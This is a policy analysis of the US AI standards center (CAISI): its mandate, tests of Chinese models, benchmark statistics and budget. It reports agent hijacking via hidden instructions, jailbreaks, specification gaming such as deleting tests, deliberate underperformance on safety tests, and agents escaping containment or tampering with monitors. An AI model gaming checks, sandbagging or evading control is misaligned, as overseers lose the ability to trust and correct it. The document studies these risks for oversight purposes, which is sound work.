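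The best evidence of how the center understood its mandate is its January 2026 request for public advice on the security of AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers attacks on a model during training or use, planted backdoors, and the behavior of models that nobody has tampered with. Its examples of that third category are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives." Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an instruction in a way its author didn't intend. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests.

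That is a large part of what researchers mean by loss of control, under a different name. The center asked about human approval for consequential actions, ways to undo what an agent has done, and whether the risks differ when a company uses an agent internally. The document also mentions possible future "catastrophic harms to public safety" from weapons. For its legal authority, the center cited NIST's existing power to support measurement research on AI systems, including their "safety and robustness to adversarial attacks," so the legal basis for its work still includes the word "safety," which Lutnick removed from the center's name.

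This is limited evidence, because a request for information does not create a test. The center also described misaligned behavior as a threat to "confidentiality, availability, or integrity," the three things that computer security traditionally protects. That description fits an agent that copies secret files to an outside server much more obviously than a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test so that its developer underestimates it, though the second case may be more worrying.

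The mandate therefore covers loss of control when somebody can describe it as a security failure. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the mandate covers it. That gives CAISI's staff more room than the June list suggests. But Biden told the institute to test for loss of control, naming models that could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. Under Lutnick's list, staff who want to run such tests have to argue that the mandate covers them.

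### What the Action Plan added

The Action Plan of 23 July 2025 was much broader than Lutnick's statement. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counted more than 90 policy goals in it, most of them unrelated to testing. But the White House gave CAISI a part in more than a dozen of these goals, shown here with the center's role in each.

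| Task | CAISI's role | Compared with June |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks, with their developers | Leads | Wider: adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
| Assess adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, and track competition | Leads | Same |
| Build and update national security evaluations | Shares the work | Same |
| Test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Leads | Wider |
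| Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Shares the work | Wider |
| Advance AI interpretability, control and robustness | Helps the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Wider |
| Hold a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws | Shares the work | Wider |
| Help federal agencies evaluate the AI systems they use | Works within NIST | Wider |
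| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | Hosts | New, but modest |
| Help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders | Shares the work | Wider |
| Write standards for high-security AI data centers | Works within NIST | Wider |
| Share information on AI security threats with critical infrastructure | Helps Homeland Security | Wider |
| Advise on an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Adviser | Wider |
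| Prepare for AI failures and incidents | Works within NIST and advises agencies | Wider |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | One of several agencies | New, but modest |

Most of these tasks extend the security work to new customers, but the program on interpretability and control goes further. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and control covers ways of keeping a system within limits its operators have set. The White House's reason for funding this research was that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. Someone worried about loss of control would want the same research, but the plan presents it as a matter of military reliability. It makes CAISI a partner in a DARPA program and doesn't ask the center to test for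 loss of control.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had co-written the 2024 letter to Congress, described interpretability, control and robustness as being at the "heart" of the plan. That overstates their prominence, since they fill one short section out of 30. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) was also enthusiastic, especially about the section on testing frontier models, but he cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

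The 2025 mandate also added testing for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden's instructions had left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The department would still have to supply most of the expertise, and the White House expected CAISI to work with agencies that had it.

The mandate treats bias inconsistently. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, although CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. At the same time, the mandate brought back testing of models' political output, but only for Chinese models, which CAISI was to check for political slant and censorship.

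All of these were "recommended policy actions," and a White House plan can't appropriate money for them. But NIST has treated at least one as an instruction. Its *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* says President Trump "tasked" CAISI through the plan with helping developers protect themselves from security risks. The plan is therefore probably a better guide than the June statement to what the center could do if it had the staff.

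### The argument over narrowing

A small government office should probably focus on the tests that nobody else can run. A university can measure bias in a chatbot about as well as NIST can, but it can't ask the National Security Agency how realistic a hacking task is. Elizabeth Kelly made the same argument for government testing, and the 2025 list stays close to it. Testers can also measure the hazards on the list, at least roughly, which makes it easier to show Congress what the money bought. Even critics accept part of this argument. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described a security-based approach as "well documented and measurable, but potentially narrow."

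The narrower mandate also made political sense, because a center that tests for hacking and chemical weapons gives Senator Ted Cruz much less to attack than NIST's earlier guidance on misinformation and social bias did. ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the change on these grounds. In the group's announcement, he called CAISI a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He had reacted in much the same way when Britain renamed its institute, arguing that security and safety "go hand in hand" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

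Carson is right about the tests. Voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations, the three main kinds of misuse and the partnerships with other agencies all survived, and they made up most of what US AISI had done. His description of the rest of the mandate is too favorable, because it leaves out that the mandate dropped the reports, the reference to testing before release, and autonomy. ARI also had a reason to stress continuity. It wanted Congress to give the center more resources and authority, which would be easier if Republicans saw the center as their own. The same announcement traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to the first Trump administration.

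Companies had also supported the broader institute, which weakens industry support as an argument for narrowing it. Lekas, a senior vice president at the software trade association SIIA, applauded the "ambitious strategic vision" of 2024, and the largest AI companies signed that year's letter to Congress. Any new support the narrower mandate won came from Republicans in Congress and the White House.

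The main objection is that the most serious risks may be the hardest to measure. Carvão and colleagues saw in the word "safety" a wider commitment to reduce harm and consider long-term and catastrophic threats, and they feared that such research would no longer have a dedicated institution. They also argued that the administration had ignored the public, citing their analysis of 10,068 comments that people and organizations had sent to the White House about the Action Plan. Close to 94% of the civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of the submissions from large technology companies favored faster development with fewer restrictions. Advocacy groups and large companies therefore wanted different things, but the figures are weaker evidence of what the public at large wanted, because the commenters were self-selected and the comments were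 about AI policy in general, not this office.

A more specific objection is that the duty to resist foreign regulation conflicts with CAISI's role as a tester. If CAISI found that an American model gives real help with a biological weapon, publishing that result would give European regulators a good reason to restrict the model. But CAISI is also supposed to represent American companies' interests against those regulators. Lutnick did limit the duty to regulation that is "burdensome and unnecessary," so CAISI could stay out of a dispute over a foreign rule it thought was justified. Still, its leaders answer to a Commerce Secretary whose department promotes American exports, and they would feel pressure to oppose the rule anyway. NIST's measurements are valuable mainly because other people believe them, and foreign governments have less reason to believe a tester whose job includes arguing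 against their laws.

The center's role as industry's "primary point of contact" has drawn similar criticism, which overlooks that Biden had made US AISI the government's primary point of contact with AI developers in 2024. Carvão and colleagues linked the role to a March 2025 OpenAI proposal to turn the institute into a single "front door" to the government for AI companies, and summed this up as "speed over scrutiny." Lutnick kept the role but changed its purpose. Biden's version was for testing "safety, security, and trustworthiness," and it made the institute responsible for telling a developer when the government thought its model could seriously harm the public. Lutnick's is for "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI, and doesn't mention a duty to warn developers.

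NIST's descriptions of the center give the critics some support. In a slide for its advisory committee a week after the announcement, NIST (2025) described the point-of-contact role and the center's place in the agency but mentioned no risks. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Tests of whether AI models can help with weapons or hacking could come under secure deployment, but NIST did not name them in any of the five areas.

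## How the center tests models, and what it has found

CAISI published its first major evaluation on 30 September 2025, four months after it was renamed. The center tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Most of the test results it has published since then also cover Chinese models.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

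According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with defined scoring methods. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

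The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. That December, CAISI republished some of the scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covered an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

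| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
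| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

CAISI compared what models cost to complete a task, because the price per token (a token is a short piece of text) can mislead. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes three times as many tokens. On this measure, one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model while performing about as well.

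The security tests covered agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing an ordinary job for a user, such as dealing with email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. To test jailbreaking, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American models responded to 8%.

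CAISI also checked whether the models' answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models. In a later test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, and it was close to uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. These percentages aren't comparable with the DeepSeek results because CAISI had expanded its set of questions before testing Kimi.

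### How fair was the comparison?

The finding that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance depends on which American model they are compared with. The headline comparison is between DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, and the best model any American company sold. That is a reasonable way to judge which country is ahead, but a poor guide for a company that wants to run a model on its own servers, because it can't do that with GPT-5 or Opus 4. The American alternative was gpt-oss, which DeepSeek V3.1 beat on four of the six tests in the table, losing only on the two hacking tests.

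NIST's announcement gave only a ratio for the hijacking result, and "12 times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because NIST gave both rates, 94% and 8%, and that gap is far too large for small details of the test to explain.

CAISI's political test looked only for the Chinese government's narratives, as the center had been instructed to do. A Chinese model that repeats party positions is a real concern for its users, but the test can't show whether American models have slants of their own.

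Lutnick went further than CAISI's testers, saying that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." MeriTalk reported that CAISI cautioned that the results were preliminary and that including a model was not an endorsement. The measurements can be sound even if the Secretary oversold them, but a foreign reader who sees a trade argument at the top of a technical announcement has some reason to wonder how CAISI chose the comparisons.

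CAISI's 2026 reports are better on this point. The center committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made a Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced one or two of each developer's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. For one Chinese model, it used the developer's custom prompt on mathematics tests because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

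### Turning scores into months

In 2026 CAISI began expressing the gap between Chinese and American models in months. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams. Percentage scores aren't a fair comparison when some students answer harder questions than others, so the theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

CAISI treats models as the students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

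p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI converts ability into a score like a chess rating, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It then looks for the American model with about the same score and counts the months since that model's release.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, gave that model a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. A 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4's closest American match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 was about as good as models released two months earlier. The two estimates differed largely because CAISI used tests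 that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language. V4 scored 44% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The cost finding had reversed since September. V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison covered only tasks that both models solved.

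Eleven weeks later, CAISI reported a smaller gap. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. The table compares the two Chinese models with two American ones.

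| Test (percent) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | No score | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
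| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The change from eight months to six may not mean that the gap narrowed. GLM-5.2 barely outscored V4 on most of the tests they shared, and CAISI had estimated V4's score on the hacking challenges from only some of the tasks. CAISI also changed the set of tests. In May, abstract reasoning was one of five equally weighted subjects, measured by a single benchmark of visual puzzles on which V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI left that subject out in July. Removing a test on which Chinese models did badly could make the gap look smaller even if nothing else had changed.

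The evidence that the gap has narrowed is better for hacking. UK AISI estimated, using its own tasks, that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI probably measures the gap in months because that is easy to understand, but the result depends on when companies choose to release their models. It also reduces a model's performance to one number. V4 solved 96% or 97% of the problems on three mathematics tests, nearly matching GPT-5.5, but did less than half as well as GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges. Someone worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking scores than from the average.

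### Safeguards on a model that anyone can download

The GLM-5.2 report has the center's most detailed published tests of safeguards. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and didn't present them as malicious.

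In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave a wrong recipe would therefore have scored as badly as one that gave a correct recipe.

CAISI had improved the hijacking test since the DeepSeek study, or at least explained it better. An agent worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks with four malicious goals, and picked the most effective attack for each model on a practice set before the real test. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight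 models but not as long as the American models.

In these tests, CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on, including filters outside the model that block dangerous requests or answers. It added no filters to the Chinese models, so part of the difference in safety may come from the filters rather than the models.

CAISI tested the models this way because it is how people would encounter each product. An OpenAI customer gets OpenAI's filters, while someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets none unless they build their own. The comparison is fair for judging risk to the public, but it doesn't show that American companies train their models to refuse more reliably. The results may even understate the risk from GLM-5.2, because anyone who has a model's parameters can alter them to remove its refusals. CAISI acknowledged this and did not test altered versions.

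### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI worked with UK AISI again in July 2026, this time on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The timing was useful because a company can no longer withdraw a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

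The institutes first used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The best possible result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

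The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network with a security team would be harder to attack.

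Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That matters more than how far the model trails the frontier, because the existence of better attackers does not make a company with weak defenses any safer.

The joint assessment also shows that these scores can be unstable. It gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report six days earlier gave it 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9, less than half the difference between the two scores. Changes in how the testers ran the model might explain the difference, as with the shifting British scores in 2024.

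Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically for cybersecurity work and delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The center has also assessed this model, and NIST lists the assessment among its publications. In Z.ai's own results, which KrASIA reported, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

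If that 54.4% is comparable with CAISI's figures, Z.ai more than doubled its score in two months and nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. But it may not be. DeepSeek's published results had made V4 look six months more advanced than CAISI found, which is a good reason to have a government tester check such claims.

### What has the center published about American models?

The center has published much less about American models. NIST's list of the center's publications since June 2025 includes no full report on an American model, so the latest is still the one on the December 2024 test of o1.

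CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on security in 2025. OpenAI described its part in a blog post, which CyberScoop covered. The American and British institutes had studied what ChatGPT could do in hacking, chemistry, biology and other areas relevant to national security. The work had since expanded to attacking OpenAI's agents to find their weaknesses, and NIST found two new vulnerabilities. This work is valuable because a company can fix a flaw before criminals hear about it. But the public learned about it mainly from OpenAI, which could choose what to include.

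The best public evidence of how the center tests American models comes from its reports on Chinese ones. To compare their abilities fairly with GLM-5.2's, CAISI ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their outer filters switched off. The public versions have those filters on, so OpenAI and Anthropic must have given the center special access. Their scores are public only in a table comparing them with the Chinese model. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes mostly grouped the best American models together without naming them.

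Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available points on ExploitBench, but the center hasn't said publicly whether its staff thought that was dangerous, what they told Anthropic, or (as with the 2024 tests) whether Anthropic changed anything.

### Cheating, error bars and monitoring

The center also studies how to test models properly, and other testers can use this work whatever they think of its politics.

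One problem in testing is cheating, which a post on the center's research blog discusses. An agent cheats when it gets a good score without doing what the tester wanted to measure. For example, if a hacking challenge comes from an old competition and the winner's explanation is online, an agent with internet access can look it up. The tester then records an ability the model hasn't demonstrated.

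Cheating is also a small example of the specification gaming that the center asked about in January 2026, so testers who find it in the records of a run learn something about how the agent behaves. Private tests reduce cheating. PortBench, for example, grades programs with test cases that the model can't see. NIST has announced that another of its units, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, is launching a program to give researchers a sequestered testbed.

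The draft guide NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks more generally, and NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge."

NIST AI 800-3, which deals with statistics, mainly distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. As ExecutiveGov explained, benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators can estimate both from the same test, but the error bars may be very different.

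In an invented example, a model tries each of a benchmark's 100 questions ten times. Each try has a 90% chance of success on the 60 easy questions and a 15% chance on the 40 hard ones, so the model's expected average is 60%.

| What the evaluator assumes | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts are independent and equally hard | 1.5 | ±3.0 |
| Only these 100 questions matter | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
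| The 100 questions are a sample from a larger population | 3.8 | ±7.5 |

The margin in the second row reflects only luck on each attempt. The variance from that luck is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.105, divided by 1,000 attempts. The third row adds the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. The chances of success have a variance of 0.135 across questions, which the evaluator divides by the 100 questions. More attempts would shrink the second row's margin toward zero, but the third row's margin would stay above 7 points unless the evaluator added more questions.

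The first row is the easiest to calculate, but it is wrong for either purpose. If a second model scored 65% on the same questions, the evaluator could be confident that it was better at those questions, but less confident that it was better at that kind of work.

NIST recommends that evaluators choose a statistical model explicitly. Generalized linear mixed models, one family it favors, estimate each question's difficulty by treating it as a draw from a larger population, much like item response theory. These models can give more precise error bars, but only if their assumptions hold. Statistical modeling cannot make CAISI's 285 hacking challenges a random sample of the world's computer systems, because they all came from one training website run by Arizona State University.

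CAISI's NIST AI 800-4 describes current practices and difficulties in monitoring models after release, based on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research. Only such monitoring can show whether users get a model to do more than testers did in the laboratory.

### Measuring help with weapons

Most of the center's tests measure what a model can do by itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the more important question is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model. On 24 November 2026 the center, by then called CAISSI, published a draft guide to measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

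Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and comparing how well the groups do. This reflects the real risk better than quizzing the model, because a model can answer questions correctly and still fail to help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

Uplift studies are slow and expensive, though, and small ones are hard to interpret. If 10 of 25 people succeed with the model and 5 of 25 succeed without it, the apparent uplift is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 25 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they have to use a harmless task and argue that it is similar enough. By the time a study ends, the developer may have released a better model.

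Uplift studies suit a center ordered to focus on "demonstrable risks," because a controlled experiment in which beginners do better with a model than without one is about as close as anyone can safely get to demonstrating such a risk.

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October under an agreement it signed with the center in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. DualChem has 600 questions, such as how to synthesize a particular kind of molecule, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale kept them private so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

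Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's risks were. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

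Sehwag presented the benchmark partly as a measure of how much help a novice could get from the models. It measures this indirectly at best, because it grades the models' answers without involving any novices. Answering an ambiguous question also isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that refused every question with a conceivable misuse would fail a chemistry student who had a legitimate one. The more worrying result is that the models' refusals didn't match the balance of risk and benefit.

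### Guidance for agents that escape control

The center's clearest work on loss of control is its guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It published this guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, gHale (2026) noted that the guidance applies especially to unreleased models and to versions with reduced safeguards.

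The three agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. They excluded cases where an attacker instructed the agent, so a hijacked agent that steals passwords doesn't count, but an agent that breaks out of its test environment on its own does. A control incident is very close to loss of control, which was missing from Lutnick's list of tasks 16 months earlier. The country's main signals intelligence agency helped write the definition.

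The ten practices fall into five stages. Suppose an agent in a hacking exercise starts attacking a real company's server. The developer should already have set up technical limits and trained its staff to respond. It should also be watching for unexpected activity and have checked that the agent can't tamper with the monitoring. Once the developer notices the attack, it should stop the agent and preserve the evidence, then strengthen the containment before starting again. Finally, it should contact the attacked company, notify the government and share information publicly.

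The guidance is voluntary. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes argued that it leaves victims exposed. The agencies included a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but a developer that wants to keep an incident quiet can ignore it, and a company whose server was attacked by an AI agent might never find out why.

UK AISI has published an incident report disclosing that, during one of its routine hacking tests, agents took sustained and unauthorized action against real people and organizations. CAISI has published advice on handling such incidents, but it has not published a comparable report of one or a test of how often agents cause them.

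Other parts of NIST are working on related problems. More than 400 people attended a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, including harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents as future work. A draft that NIST (2026) released in November classifies attacks on AI agents and ways to counter them. This is ordinary security work, since it assumes that a human attacker is responsible.

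### Which risks have published results

The table covers what the center and its partners have published since June 2025.

| Risk area | Published test results | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Several Chinese models, with American scores for comparison | No full report on an American model |
| Agent hijacking and jailbreaks | DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, with American scores for comparison | American models tested with extra filters |
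| Biological weapons | Whether models answer sensitive questions | Accuracy of the answers; uplift |
| Chemical weapons | DualChem, published by Scale | Uplift |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Everything |
| Chinese political narratives | DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking | Any other government's narratives |
| Backdoors in foreign models | None among the main findings NIST announced | Whether anyone has found one |
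| Loss of control | None; guidance only | How often agents escape control, and how well developers can stop them |
| Models used only inside companies | None; guidance only | What these models can do and how companies supervise them |
| Bias and other social harms | None | Everything |

The center's testing covers hacking far better than the other risks. Hacking is the easiest of these risks to test, because an attack on a simulated network either works or fails and nobody gets hurt. The center has published far less on biological weapons, although Lutnick named them alongside hacking.

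The gap in testing models used only inside companies may matter most. A developer can use a powerful model for months to write code or do research before releasing it, and some models may never go on sale. Tests that begin at public release miss that period. The October guidance notes that an unreleased model can cause an incident during training, but the center has published no results on such a model.

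The center may have run tests without publishing the results. It works with intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, which would have good reasons to keep results on nuclear or biological weapons secret. Its agreements with companies may also limit what it can disclose, and in 2026 it received an order to stop publishing reports. CAISI has used special versions of American models as comparisons, which is direct evidence that it can test more than it reports on. It may well have tested some of those models for loss of control, but nobody outside the center can check whether it did or how good the tests were.

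## How much money the center has, and the campaign for more

According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Congress has given the center $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. That amount stayed the same while Lutnick and the White House gave the center more work. Supporters in both parties now think it is far too small.

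### Where the $15 million comes from

In March 2024, Congress gave NIST "up to" $10 million to set up the institute but cut the agency's overall budget by nearly 12% that year, FedScoop reported. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked for another $10 million and didn't get it.

For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. Congress rejected the cut and provided $1.847 billion for the whole agency, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Under the explanatory statement that accompanies the law, as quoted by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million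 on the center. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given the center less and still followed the statement.

The center also had money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernize their technology (MeriTalk). In July 2024, the General Services Administration announced that the fund would give the Commerce Department $10 million to support the institute's growth (GSA 2024). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts this money across fiscal 2025 and 2026. Half of it plus the $10 million appropriation equals the $15 million that IFP gives as the center's operating budget.

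| Fiscal year | From Congress | From the fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | None | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | About $15 million |
| 2027, as requested | $27 million | None | $27 million |
| 2027, at the 2026 rate | About $10 million | None | About $10 million |

IFP calls the fund's money a loan, while Stevens called it a "one-time grant." If the center has to repay it, $15 million overstates what the center can afford over the long run. The money was temporary either way, so unless some of it is left over, the center started fiscal 2027 with about a third less than it had the year before.

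### Fiscal 2027 in the House and Senate

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values." The request would also add 34 staff positions for AI work.

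NIST's own budget officials gave a slightly different total. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) showed the center growing from $11 million to $28 million. According to the House Science Committee, NIST's AI work as a whole would get $17 million more, of which just under $1 million is an adjustment to existing programs. The NIST slides appear to credit all $17 million to the center, which probably explains the difference.

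The same request that would expand the center would shrink the rest of NIST, cutting the agency's total from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that drop comes from one-time projects that individual members of Congress had added, but even excluding them, NIST's budget would fall 28%. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. These cuts matter to the center because it borrows NIST's scientists and relies on its reputation.

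On 13 May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its version of the bill that funds NIST. The bill would give NIST more money overall than the administration requested, but not more for its laboratories. According to the committee's Democrats, NIST's research and measurement programs would get $725 million excluding community projects, $119 million below the 2026 level. That is also about $4 million less than the administration requested. Any increase for the center would have to come out of other laboratory work.

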